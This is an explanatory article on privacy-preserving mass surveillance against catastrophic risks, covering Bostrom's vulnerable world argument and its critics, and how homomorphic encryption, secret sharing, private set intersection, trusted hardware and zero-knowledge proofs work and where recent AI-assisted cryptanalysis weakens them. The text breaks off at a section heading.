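# Privacy-preserving surveillance against catastrophic threats: what homomorphic encryption and zero-knowledge proofs can and cannot do

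## Why consider monitoring everyone, and what could cryptography change?

Privacy-preserving surveillance is monitoring that gives the people who run it certain agreed facts and hides everything else from them. A dog that sniffs luggage for explosives is an old, simple example. Newer proposals rely on cryptography, particularly homomorphic encryption and zero-knowledge proofs. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Some researchers hope a state could use these tools to search a whole population's messages or laboratory orders for signs of a planned massacre, while learning nothing about anyone who was not planning one.

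Much of the interest in privacy-preserving surveillance comes from people who fear that technology will one day let a handful of people kill on a scale that now takes an army. Punishing the killers afterwards would do little good, so somebody would have to stop them beforehand. Since nobody knows in advance who they are, that might mean watching everyone. Liberal societies have good reasons to refuse, so the argument for watching everyone needs a close look before the cryptography does.

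### The vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the argument at length in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

His main illustration is an alternative history called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose it had needed only a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. Szilard could urge his colleagues to stop publishing, but to persuade them he would have to explain why, which would spread the secret. A government could ban physics, but the dismissed physicists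 would wonder why, and some would eventually guess the reason. It could confiscate glass and batteries, though people would hide some and shards of glass would remain for years. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists and people who were just curious would be blowing up cities.

Nothing obvious in the physics of 1933 ruled this out. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost around $50,000 if bought as electricity at about five cents per kilowatt-hour, so energy is not what makes bombs expensive.

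Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition is roughly the present state of the world, and it has three parts:

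- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to do things that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
- **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motivations.** People and states want many different things, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

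Some of the dangers Bostrom describes have little to do with private individuals, such as a weapon that rewards whichever state strikes first. Watching citizens does not help much there. The case for monitoring everyone rests on the easy-nukes kind of danger, and for that kind the argument runs roughly like this:

1. If technology keeps developing, it will at some point put the power to devastate civilization within reach of individuals or small groups.
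2. In a large enough population, some of them will use it.
3. Secrecy, bans, deterrence and persuasion cannot reliably stop them.
4. So civilization survives only if states can interrupt nearly every attempt, and only if no state opts out.

The first premise is the hypothesis itself. On the second, Bostrom finds it plausible that the undeterrable residual includes more than one person in a million, which would be more than eight thousand people in a world of eight billion. The easy nukes example provides most of the support for the third premise. Secrets leak, scientists rediscover them, and nobody can restrict access to ingredients found in every kitchen. Deterrence also fails, by definition, against people who do not mind the consequences.

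Persuasion fails because even halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would barely reduce the risk. Nobody knows how many such people a given black ball would require. It might be one, or it might be hundreds of thousands. If the threshold is equally likely to fall in any of, say, five successive powers of ten, then halving the number of willing people changes the outcome only when the threshold lies between the old number and the new one. That gap covers log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of one power of ten, which is 6 percent of the range. Bostrom puts the reduction in risk at 5 or 10 percent.

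Bostrom concludes that the world needs preventive policing good enough to catch people who begin preparing an act of mass destruction. He concludes that it also needs global governance, because a single state that declined to watch its citizens could harbor the person who kills billions. He writes that a state that refused to do so because its constitution protects privacy would be "a delinquent member of the international community".

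To show how far such policing might go, Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names on purpose. He estimates that the scheme would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. Software blurs intimate body parts, and it can hold back faces and names until an investigation needs them. These measures protect privacy only a little, because somebody still holds the footage and decides when to release the names.

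Bostrom stops short of recommending surveillance. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He writes that the hypothesis gives a reason for surveillance roughly in proportion to how likely the hypothesis is to be true, and he declines to weigh that reason against the reasons not to surveil.

### Objections and replies

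Very few people want to destroy a city, let alone civilization. Most terrorists have political aims, which usually require the world to survive. Bostrom accepts that people who want such destruction are rare, but argues that a large population is still likely to contain a few. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks both would probably have used them. The strength of his argument depends on the technology. In one of his scenarios, devastation takes hundreds of separate bombers, so the scarcity and incompetence of such people greatly reduce the risk. In another, five semi-skilled people working for a year can make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, so scarcity offers almost no protection.

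Surveillance might also enlarge the residual. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule breeds people who hate the world, so creeping surveillance could produce more of the people it is meant to catch. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence for a causal claim. And by Bostrom's arithmetic, if halving the residual removes only a few percent of the risk, doubling it adds only a few percent, so the effect would have to be very large to defeat the argument for surveillance by itself.

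Nobody has shown the hypothesis to be true, and it is hard to see how anyone could. As Nielsen observes, it concerns all possible future technologies, in all their combinations, and no experiment covers that. He calls a rough converse the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if policing and governance stay as they are. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

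Nielsen nonetheless takes the danger seriously. In his own thought experiment, he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, each grain sealed in a thin inert coating. Fire would be unknown there and would seem impossible. Yet magnesium burns hot enough to draw oxygen out of carbon dioxide, so the first chemist to make a strong enough spark might set the whole surface on fire. Nielsen has done only basic checks of the chemistry. Even if it holds, the example shows that a world can be vulnerable without its inhabitants suspecting it, but not how likely it is that ours is vulnerable, and Bostrom's argument depends on that probability. Ćirković would therefore start by mapping which lines of technology lead to danger, before anyone builds a panopticon.

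The most obvious objection is that a state able to watch everyone is itself a catastrophic risk. Bostrom agrees that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority hunt down dissenters. Timing makes the problem worse, because a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, so the system would have to exist beforehand, perhaps on standby. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building the system creates a risk even if no one intends to use it. He replies that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a brutal one begun in panic, which is a guess about politics, and that the risk might be worth bearing anyway, which assumes the threat is real.

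In a 2020 forum post, *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?*, Chris Leong raised the idea of a system that would look for mass killing and ignore everything else. One reader answered that governments would soon lobby to use the system against ordinary terrorism too, and that people who felt watched would grow timid because they would not believe any technical guarantees. The reader preferred targeted controls, such as sales records for synthetic biology modeled on those for guns. Leong replied that such controls work tolerably when one attacker can kill a hundred people but would probably fail when one could kill millions. Bostrom himself suggests that it may be prudent to start with narrow measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA, but he doubts that they would be enough.

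After this exchange, the case for universal monitoring still depends on a threat nobody can yet measure. But much of the opposition concerns what else a monitoring system would reveal and who could use it for other purposes, and a technical proposal could help with those concerns. Bostrom spends one paragraph on this possibility, suggesting that "some fancy cryptographic footwork" might produce surveillance that works and still resists subversion.

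### The bag and the dog

People usually discuss surveillance as a trade-off between security and privacy. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined that assumption in a 2018 talk in San Francisco. Suppose a police officer wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb. Without tools, the officer can find out only by opening the bag, which also exposes the owner's medicines, letters and underwear.

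If the officer has a sniffer dog, the officer can open a bag only when the dog barks. With a perfect dog, the officer would learn only the one fact that matters for security. Real dogs sometimes bark by mistake, and the officer then opens an innocent person's bag, so a more accurate dog protects privacy better. The owner can also see that the officer used a dog and hear whether it barked, which makes it hard for the officer to lie. Garfinkel thinks this eases a second supposed trade-off, between security and accountability. Agencies invoke that trade-off when they say that publishing their methods would help criminals evade them.

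The trade-off therefore depends partly on the tools available. The officer needed to know only whether the bag held a bomb, but without the dog, finding out would have meant seeing everything else in the bag. This is the bundling problem, in which learning one needed fact often means learning many others. Garfinkel calls such information "lumpy". A driver's license has the same problem. A doorman needs to know only whether a customer is old enough to enter, but the license also shows a name and address. Cutting out the date of birth and showing only that piece would not help, because it would not prove the customer's age.

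The license example comes from *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020), which describes two related problems. Once someone has a copy of data, little besides law and conscience restrains how they use it. If society appoints an overseer to check on them, the overseer sees the data too, and someone must then check on the overseer.

Bomb-sniffing dogs can check bags without revealing what else is inside. The hope behind privacy-preserving surveillance is that software can check messages and records in the same way, with cryptography preventing the software's owners from seeing what it examines. Andrew Trask (2017), in *Safe crime detection*, proposed using encrypted neural networks to detect crime. In a talk the next year, Garfinkel argued more broadly that data can be analyzed without being collected in readable form. Bostrom then published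 his paper, in which he thanked Garfinkel and Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology. Drexler had supplied the name "structured transparency", which Trask, Garfinkel and others developed into a general framework in 2020.

Nielsen reached a similar idea in 2023, out of unease at Bostrom's remedy. He asked whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. He uses "provable" to mean mathematical proof where possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He finds it encouraging that existing surveillance agencies mostly work with little outside oversight and no competition, since this suggests that designers have hardly begun to explore the alternatives. That is a reason to look for better designs, though there may be none to find. Drexler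 (2024), in *Security without dystopia*, applied the idea to arms control as well as domestic policing.

### Five parts of structured transparency

Trask and colleagues say a system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces agreed standards about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with the knowledge. They divide this task into five parts and illustrate each with a posted letter. The last column uses the sniffer dog to show what each part would mean in a search.

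| Part | What it secures | The letter | The dog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input privacy | Those who process the data do not learn it | The envelope | The handler does not look inside the bag |
| Output privacy | The result does not expose more about the data than the parties agreed | The writer leaves sensitive details out | A bark gives away explosives and nothing else |
| Input verification | The data is genuine and comes from the right source | The signature | The dog sniffs this traveler's bag, not a substitute |
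| Output verification | The process ran as agreed | The wax seal | The owner hears whether the dog barked |
| Flow governance | Only those with authority can change the arrangement | A safe that only the recipient can open | Rules on who may retrain the dog, and for what |

Homomorphic encryption provides input privacy but requires heavy computation even for simple tasks. Zero-knowledge proofs help with verification. For example, a customer could prove to a doorman that an official record shows they are over eighteen without showing the record. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result without revealing their data to one another. It can also help with governance, because a designer can require several independent bodies to take part before any computation runs.

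Output privacy fits surveillance poorly. Its best-known tool, differential privacy, adds random noise to statistics so that no one can infer much about any individual from them. That suits a health survey, but a search for a terrorist is meant to reveal a fact about an individual. The most a designer can do is ensure that the search reveals only that fact and seldom identifies the wrong person.

The framework also doesn't specify which facts a system should reveal. A trainer could teach a detection dog to find banned books as well as bombs, if the books had a detectable scent. Trask and colleagues call their tools "morally agnostic" and note that a company could analyze its users' behavior under perfect encryption and then use the results to manipulate them.

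For a liberal society, then, privacy is only one of the values at stake. Another is freedom from arbitrary power, which means that officials cannot decide alone whom to watch or what to look for. Bostrom suggests for this reason that several independent parties should have to consent before a surveillance system operates. A third is due process, which requires that suspicion rest on adequate grounds and that the accused can challenge it. Automation might improve on current practice here. Garfinkel points out that "probable cause" implies some threshold of probability, yet hardly anyone knows how often a given officer's hunches are right. Testers can measure a program's error rate, though, and the public can argue about whether it is too high.

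Free speech and association are harder to protect through technical design. People who think someone may be listening are more careful about what they say and whom they associate with, even if the listener can't decrypt anything. A proof that the system ignores political talk would reassure them only if they understood it or trusted someone who did.

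## How can a computer search data it cannot read?

Encryption turns a readable message into a scrambled one, called a ciphertext, and a key turns it back. Public-key encryption uses two keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, which its owner hands out freely, but decrypting takes the private key. The security comes from a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in an instant, but nobody knows how to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. RSA, the first fully practical public-key scheme, dates from 1978 and relies on that difficulty.

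Normally, a server that stores ciphertexts can do little with them except send them back. With homomorphic encryption, the server can do arithmetic on the ciphertexts and return an encrypted result that decrypts to the correct answer.

### Adding numbers under encryption

The cryptographer Pascal Paillier published a scheme in 1999 that adds encrypted numbers. The public key is a number n, the product of two secret primes. All the arithmetic is modulo n², which means dividing by n² and keeping only the remainder. To encrypt a number m, the sender picks a random number r and computes

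c = (n + 1)^m × r^n modulo n²

With the primes 5 and 7, n is 35, n + 1 is 36 and n² is 1225. To encrypt 3 with the random number 2, the sender multiplies 36³ by 2³⁵, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 1225 at each step. The two powers become 106 and 18, and their product becomes 683. Encrypting 4 with the random number 3 gives 1062. A server that knows neither 3 nor 4 can multiply 683 by 1062 and take the remainder in the same way to get 146.

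The owner of the private key knows the primes, 5 and 7, and can therefore work out 12, the smallest positive number divisible by both 5 − 1 and 7 − 1. Raising 146 to the 12th power gives 491 modulo 1,225 (35²). Subtracting 1 and dividing by 35 gives 14. The owner then multiplies by 3 to undo the factor of 12, since 3 × 12 = 36 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 35. The result, 14 × 3 = 42, leaves a remainder of 7, the sum of 3 and 4.

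The method works because multiplying powers adds their exponents, so 36³ × 36⁴ is 36⁷. The random parts combine into another random part, and raising the result to the 12th power removes it. Without the random numbers, an eavesdropper could encrypt 0, 1, 2 and so on and see which result matched. Real keys use an n of 600 digits or more, because 35 is easy to factor.

This is enough for a simple kind of search. Raising a ciphertext to the 9th power multiplies the hidden number by 9. Suppose a server holds three readable records, 5, 9 and 12, and a client wants the second without revealing which one. The client sends encryptions of 0, 1 and 0. The server raises the first ciphertext to the 5th power, the second to the 9th and the third to the 12th, then multiplies the results. The product is an encryption of 0 × 5 + 1 × 9 + 0 × 12, which is 9. The server does the same work on every record and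 cannot tell which one the client received. Cryptographers call this private information retrieval.

### Multiplication, noise and bootstrapping

Most searches need multiplication as well as addition. Comparing two encrypted values, or running a neural network whose weights are also encrypted, means multiplying one encrypted number by another. A scheme that can add and multiply without limit can run any program, because programs reduce to logic on bits. Multiplying two bits is the logical AND, and adding them modulo 2 is the exclusive OR. Cryptographers call such a scheme fully homomorphic. They had wanted one since 1978, but nobody knew how to build it until Craig Gentry, a doctoral student at Stanford, found a way in 2009.

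Today's practical schemes are based on a problem called learning with errors, or LWE. It concerns regular grids of points, called lattices, in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In a toy version, the private key is a single number, 17, and all arithmetic is modulo 100. Each message is a single digit, which the sender multiplies by 10 to leave room for small errors.

To encrypt 3, the sender picks a random multiplier, say 23, and computes 23 × 17, which is 91 modulo 100, as is all the arithmetic here. The sender adds 30 for the message and 1 as a deliberate random error, which gives 22. The ciphertext is the pair (23, 22). Encrypting 4 with multiplier 58 and error 2 gives (58, 28). Adding the pairs gives (81, 50). To decrypt the sum, the key holder computes 81 × 17, which is 77, and subtracts it from 50 to get 73. Rounding to the nearest ten gives 70, so the answer is 7.

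The errors provide the security. Without them, an attacker who knew a few messages could recover the key by solving simultaneous equations. With them, every step of the solution mixes errors together until they drown the answer. (Real keys are long lists of numbers, since anyone could guess a key below 100.)

The errors also accumulate for honest users. The sum above came out as 73, with an error of 3, and an error of more than 5 would have rounded to the wrong digit. Multiplication increases the error much faster. Multiplying the hidden values, 31 and 42, gives 1302, and dividing by 10 to restore the scale gives 130.2 instead of 120. The error is now too large to round away, because each original error was multiplied by the other message. Real schemes use a modulus hundreds of bits long, which leaves far more room for error, but that room still runs out after a fixed number of successive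 multiplications. A larger modulus allows more multiplications but makes the scheme easier to attack, so the designer has to lengthen the key, and everything slows down.

Gentry's solution, bootstrapping, starts from the fact that decryption removes the noise. Decryption is itself a calculation, so a server can run it under encryption:

1. The owner encrypts the private key and gives the server that encrypted copy.
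2. The server takes a noisy ciphertext and runs the decryption procedure on it, using the encrypted key in place of the readable one.
3. The result is the original message, still encrypted. The rounding step has discarded the old noise, and only the noise from running the procedure remains.
4. If that leaves room for at least one more multiplication, the server can continue and repeat the refresh whenever it needs to.

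Gentry compared this to a jeweler whose workers assemble rings through the gloves of a locked box. The gloves stiffen after a minute, so the jeweler supplies a second box with the first box's key inside. A worker puts the first box into the second, unlocks it there and continues with the second box's fresh gloves. The technique needs an extra assumption, that an encryption of the private key under its own public key reveals nothing. Cryptographers generally believe this but have not proved it from LWE alone.

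### Who holds the key

Homomorphic encryption hides data from the computer that processes it, but not from whoever holds the private key. The key holder can decrypt the result and any of the original ciphertexts they obtain, so who is protected from whom depends on who holds the key.

If a phone's owner holds the key, the owner can query a company's database without the company learning the question. This is useless for catching murderers, because when the owner is the suspect, only the suspect sees the answer.

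Suppose instead that the police hold the key and send a bank an encrypted list of account numbers. The bank searches its own readable records and returns an encrypted result. The bank doesn't learn whom the police suspect, which protects the investigation. Its customers get much less protection because, although the police receive only the matching records, they choose the list, and the bank can't see whether it covers every member of the opposition.

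Citizens could also encrypt their data under the agency's public key and send it to an independent operator, who would run an agreed search and pass on only the result. Their privacy would then depend on the operator never giving the agency the ciphertexts, and an agency that seized the operator's servers could decrypt all of them. The result alone also doesn't show which calculation the operator ran, so checking that requires a separate proof.

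### Companion tools

**Threshold secret sharing** deals with the key holder most directly. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three judges should be able to recover it. The secret becomes the height of a straight line at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 3x, with all arithmetic done modulo 11. The judges receive the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 and 5. Two points determine a line, so the first two judges can calculate its height at x = 0 by doubling 10 and subtracting 2, which gives 18, or 7 modulo 11. One judge alone cannot work out the secret, because every possible secret fits some line through that judge's point. Requiring three judges takes a parabola instead of a line.

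In a well-designed system, each judge uses a share of the key to carry out part of the decryption, and the judges combine the results without ever assembling the key. Users have to trust that fewer judges than the threshold will collude, and that enough will stay available and willing to take part. If enough judges do collude, they can decrypt data without leaving a trace.

**Secure multiparty computation** often applies the same idea to the data itself. Suppose three hospitals want to total their cases of a rare infection without revealing their individual counts. Each hospital splits its count into three random-looking numbers that add up to the count modulo 100, keeps one, and sends one to each of the other two hospitals.

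| Hospital | Cases | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12 | 45 | 80 | 87 |
| B | 30 | 61 | 9 | 60 |
| C | 7 | 28 | 50 | 29 |
| Total modulo 100 | 49 | 34 | 39 | 76 |

Each hospital adds up the shares it holds and announces the total. The three totals, 34, 39 and 76, add to 149, which leaves a remainder of 49 when divided by 100. The parties can also multiply shared numbers, but they have to exchange messages to do it, so network speed often limits how fast the computation runs. In 2008 about 1,200 Danish farmers traded sugar-beet contracts through an auction that computed on secret-shared bids.

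Depending on the protocol, users trust that at least one party, or a majority, won't collude. The more efficient protocols also assume that everyone follows the instructions. No protocol can hide what the answer itself reveals. If A and B pool their counts, they can subtract their combined 42 cases from the total of 49 and learn that C had 7.

**Private set intersection** finds the entries that two lists share without revealing the rest. Suppose an airline has Ana, Ben and Chloe on a flight, and an agency has Ben and Dmitri on a watchlist. The agency should learn only that Ben is on board. Comparing hashes of the names would not be secure. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string that nobody can reverse, but anyone who receives the strings can hash guessed names until one matches. Names and phone numbers are easier to guess than the titles of papers, and even a title has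 been guessed this way. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Now It Can Be Told* how the cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson posted the hash of an unreleased paper's title to prove later that he had known it. Michael DeBono then used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched.

An **oblivious pseudorandom function** prevents this kind of guessing by adding a secret key. Suppose the agency holds the key 5, all arithmetic is modulo 23, and a hash has turned Ben's name into 4.

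1. The airline picks a random number, 3, and sends 4³, which leaves 18.
2. The agency raises 18 to its secret power 5, which leaves 3, and sends that back.
3. The airline removes its random number by raising 3 to the power 4, which leaves 12. (The power 4 undoes the power 3 because powers of these numbers repeat every 11 steps, and 3 × 4 leaves 1 modulo 11.)

The airline now has 4⁵, which does leave a remainder of 12, but it never saw the key. The agency saw only 18, which could have come from any name. If the agency has scrambled its watchlist with the same key, the two sides can compare scrambled entries, and the protocol can deliver the matches to either side or both. Nobody can test a guess without asking the key holder, who can limit the number of requests. SecureDNA, a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA, relies on this property.

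Users have to trust the key holder to keep the key secret and enforce the limit. They also have to trust that both lists are genuine, because an agency can learn the whole passenger list by submitting the whole phone book.

**Trusted execution environments** use hardware instead of mathematics to stop a machine's owner from reading the data it processes. A chip loads a program into a sealed area, computes a fingerprint of the program, and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built in. A user checks the signature and fingerprint to confirm that this is the agreed program, then sends encrypted data, which the chip decrypts only inside the sealed area. The messaging app Signal uses such an environment to find out which of a user's contacts have the app without seeing the address book.

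Users must trust the manufacturer, the chip's design and anyone with physical access to it. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, using a device they built for under $1,000 to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted a key that Intel chips use to certify their programs, and stole signing keys from software running inside the protected area on AMD machines. The attack requires access to the machine, which an agency running its own surveillance system would have. Intel is also dropping SGX, which seals off a single program, in favor of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. TDX seals off a whole virtual machine, so users have to trust more software.

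### Speed and cost

An ordinary search is fast because the program uses an index to go straight to the right entry and skip the rest. A fully private search cannot skip records, because skipping one would reveal that it didn't match. For every query, the server must process the whole database and run both sides of any branch in the program. Each operation is also far slower on ciphertexts than on plain numbers, often by a factor of thousands or more.

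Early implementations were hardly usable. Gentry and Shai Halevi's 2011 implementation took between 30 seconds and 30 minutes for a single bootstrapping step, depending on the security level. By 2016, a scheme by Ilaria Chillotti and colleagues could do it in under a tenth of a second, though only for one bit at a time.

Simple lookups now take little computation. *One Server for the Price of Two* (Henzinger, Hong and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that searches about 10 gigabytes per second on each processor core. To use a one-gigabyte database, a client downloads 121 megabytes of helper data once and then exchanges 242 kilobytes per query. At that speed, each query to a one-terabyte database takes about 100 seconds of one core's time. That is practical for occasional queries, but the computing time adds up quickly for a system that runs a query about every citizen every day.

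Homomorphic encryption is already in everyday use for matching images. Since 2024, Apple's iPhones have been able to use it to recognize landmarks in photos. The phone turns part of a picture into a list of numbers that describes it, encrypts the list and sends it to a server, which compares it with the lists for known landmarks and returns encrypted scores. The comparison takes only multiplication and addition, so it suits the encryption well. The phone also tells the server which part of the index to search, so that the server doesn't have to search all of it. This leaks a little information, so Apple mixes in fake requests and sends them all through a relay that hides the phone's address. The startup Niobium (2026) has published a similar search program for its encrypted cloud service, in which the server learns neither the query nor which records matched.

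Language models are much harder to run on data the computer cannot read, because a single word of output takes billions of multiplications, along with steps that are hard to express as multiplication and addition. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran LLaMA-7B, a small model, across three servers with secure multiparty computation and needed about five minutes per token (a word or part of one). Cachemir, a 2026 system that uses homomorphic encryption on a graphics processor, takes just under 100 seconds per token for a model of similar size. At that rate, a 300-token reply takes about eight hours.

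Dedicated chips should narrow the gap. In February 2026 Intel demonstrated Heracles, a processor for homomorphic encryption that ran basic operations about 1,000 to 5,500 times as fast as an Intel server processor. In one demonstration, an encrypted query to check that a voter's ballot had been registered correctly took 15 milliseconds on the server processor and 14 microseconds on Heracles. At those speeds, checking 100 million ballots would take 17 days on the server processor and 23 minutes on Heracles. A simple encrypted lookup for an entire country is therefore within reach, but running a large language model on everyone's encrypted messages is not.

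Trusted execution environments add little delay. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that running language models in the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chip slowed most typical queries by less than 7 percent. Anyone who wants to monitor text with a capable model today will therefore be strongly tempted to trust a chip to keep the data private.

### Has AI weakened the mathematics?

The fast homomorphic schemes are all secure only if lattice problems are hard to solve, and people have wrongly claimed before that they are not. In April 2024 Yilei Chen announced an efficient quantum algorithm for one of these problems, learning with errors (LWE). Within days two readers independently found a bug that Chen could not fix, according to the correction to *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (2024). In August 2026 Daniel Simon, whose work helped to found quantum computing, posted a draft claiming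 a fast quantum algorithm for a related problem, but *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026) notes that several essential proofs are only sketches.

The result Anthropic published on November 30, 2026 is more serious. An internal version of its Claude model found a quantum algorithm for structured lattices. In an unstructured lattice scheme, the public key contains a large table of random numbers. A structured scheme generates the table from a few short lists by a repeating algebraic pattern, so its keys are much smaller and it runs much faster. The new algorithm exploits this pattern. Cryptographers knew the pattern might help an attacker, but the best practical attacks had not used it.

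CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers who saw the work in advance, gives the running time as roughly n to the power log n, where n is the degree (the length of each short list) and the rank (the number of lists) stays fixed. That grows much more slowly than the exponential time people had expected. The attack is still far from practical, because it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main American standards for resisting quantum computers. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. NIST (2026), which issued the standards, says it remains confident in them.

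That reassurance applies only partly to homomorphic encryption, because the attack's advantage grows with the degree. ML-KEM keeps the degree at 256 and gets stronger by adding lists, and Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, puts the degrees in standardized schemes at no more than 1,024. The common homomorphic schemes instead keep the rank very low and use degrees from about 4,000 to 65,000, in the same family of algebraic structures that the attack exploits. If we ignore the constants and take the running time as exactly n^(log₂ n), doubling the degree from 32,768 to 65,536 raises the running time from 2²²⁵ to 2²⁵⁶. Under the old assumption, with everything else fixed, the same doubling would have roughly squared it. The true constants are enormous, so nobody is close to decrypting data this way. But the panel's estimates are for ML-KEM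 and ML-DSA, and homomorphic encryption uses degrees closer to where the attack is strongest.

Aaronson concluded that the structured problems can no longer count as hard for quantum computers. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes his later update, which adds that the attack's cost also grows exponentially with the rank, so much depends on whether someone can reduce that growth. The growth protects low-rank schemes least. Designers could switch to unstructured lattices, whose foundations Anthropic's other results strengthened, but the encryption would be even slower. They could also delete ciphertexts promptly, because an attacker can copy an archive now and wait for a better algorithm. An archive of a population's encrypted messages would have to stay secure for as long as the people in it could be harmed.

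There has been a smaller advance in attacks that run on ordinary computers. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a note that ChatGPT wrote under the direction of the cryptographer Nigel Smart, derives an attack whose running time grows slightly more slowly than exponentially. The note starts with keys made only of zeros and ones, then extends the method to other keys. It does not claim that the attack is practical. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports a much stronger attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, but HAWK relies on a different lattice problem from the one behind homomorphic encryption.

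Some of the companion tools face a more immediate danger. On December 2, 2026, American security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in cryptography now in use. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed this three days later and said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers. Neither the agencies nor the companies have published details. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) infers from the agencies' instructions that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought.

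Many oblivious pseudorandom functions, and the private set intersection protocols that use them, run on those curves. If Valsorda is right, an attacker could work out the secret key from a single query and its answer, then test unlimited guesses against the scrambled list. The queries would stay hidden, because a fresh random number disguises each one perfectly. Larger curves would be a stopgap. Paillier's scheme, like RSA, depends on factoring being hard, and the agencies still accept RSA. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), Steven Bellovin takes that as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring. A large quantum computer would break both the curves and Paillier's scheme.

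A system can also fail while its underlying mathematics holds. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to test published constructions and found that eight failed to deliver what their designers had promised. One was a lattice-based voting protocol that was supposed to stop voters from proving how they had voted. All eight failures came from mistakes in the constructions and left the underlying assumptions intact.

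In 2021 Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed that CKKS, a popular homomorphic encryption scheme for approximate arithmetic, leaves traces of its noise in the decrypted answer. Someone who has both the ciphertext and the exact decrypted answer can use those traces to recover the private key. A monitoring agency could therefore reveal its key without noticing if it sent decrypted results back to the operator that computed them. The usual remedy is to add fresh noise to an answer before sharing it.

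## How can someone prove they followed a rule without showing the data?

A zero-knowledge proof can show an auditor which encrypted search an operator ran without revealing the data. The search result alone doesn't show this. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in 1985.

### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

*ZKPs* (Kassaras and Maglaras, 2020) uses the example of a color-blind friend who holds a red ball and a green ball and thinks they are identical. The friend shows you one ball, hides both behind their back, then shows you either the same ball or the other one. You say whether the friend switched. If you were bluffing, you would guess right half the time and get through 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, the friend is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

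A zero-knowledge proof needs three properties. The prover is the person making the claim, and the verifier is the person checking it.

- **Completeness.** If the statement is true and both people follow the protocol, the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness.** If the statement is false, a cheating prover cannot get the verifier to accept it, except with a very small probability.
- **Zero knowledge.** The verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

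Zero knowledge is the hardest property to establish, because it rules out everything a verifier might deduce about the secret. Cryptographers prove it with a simulator, a procedure that produces fake records of the conversation without using the secret. The color-blind friend could film a fake session by agreeing on the switches with an actor beforehand, and the film would look the same as a real one. If the verifier could have produced the record without the secret, the real conversation revealed nothing about it.

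### A proof in small numbers

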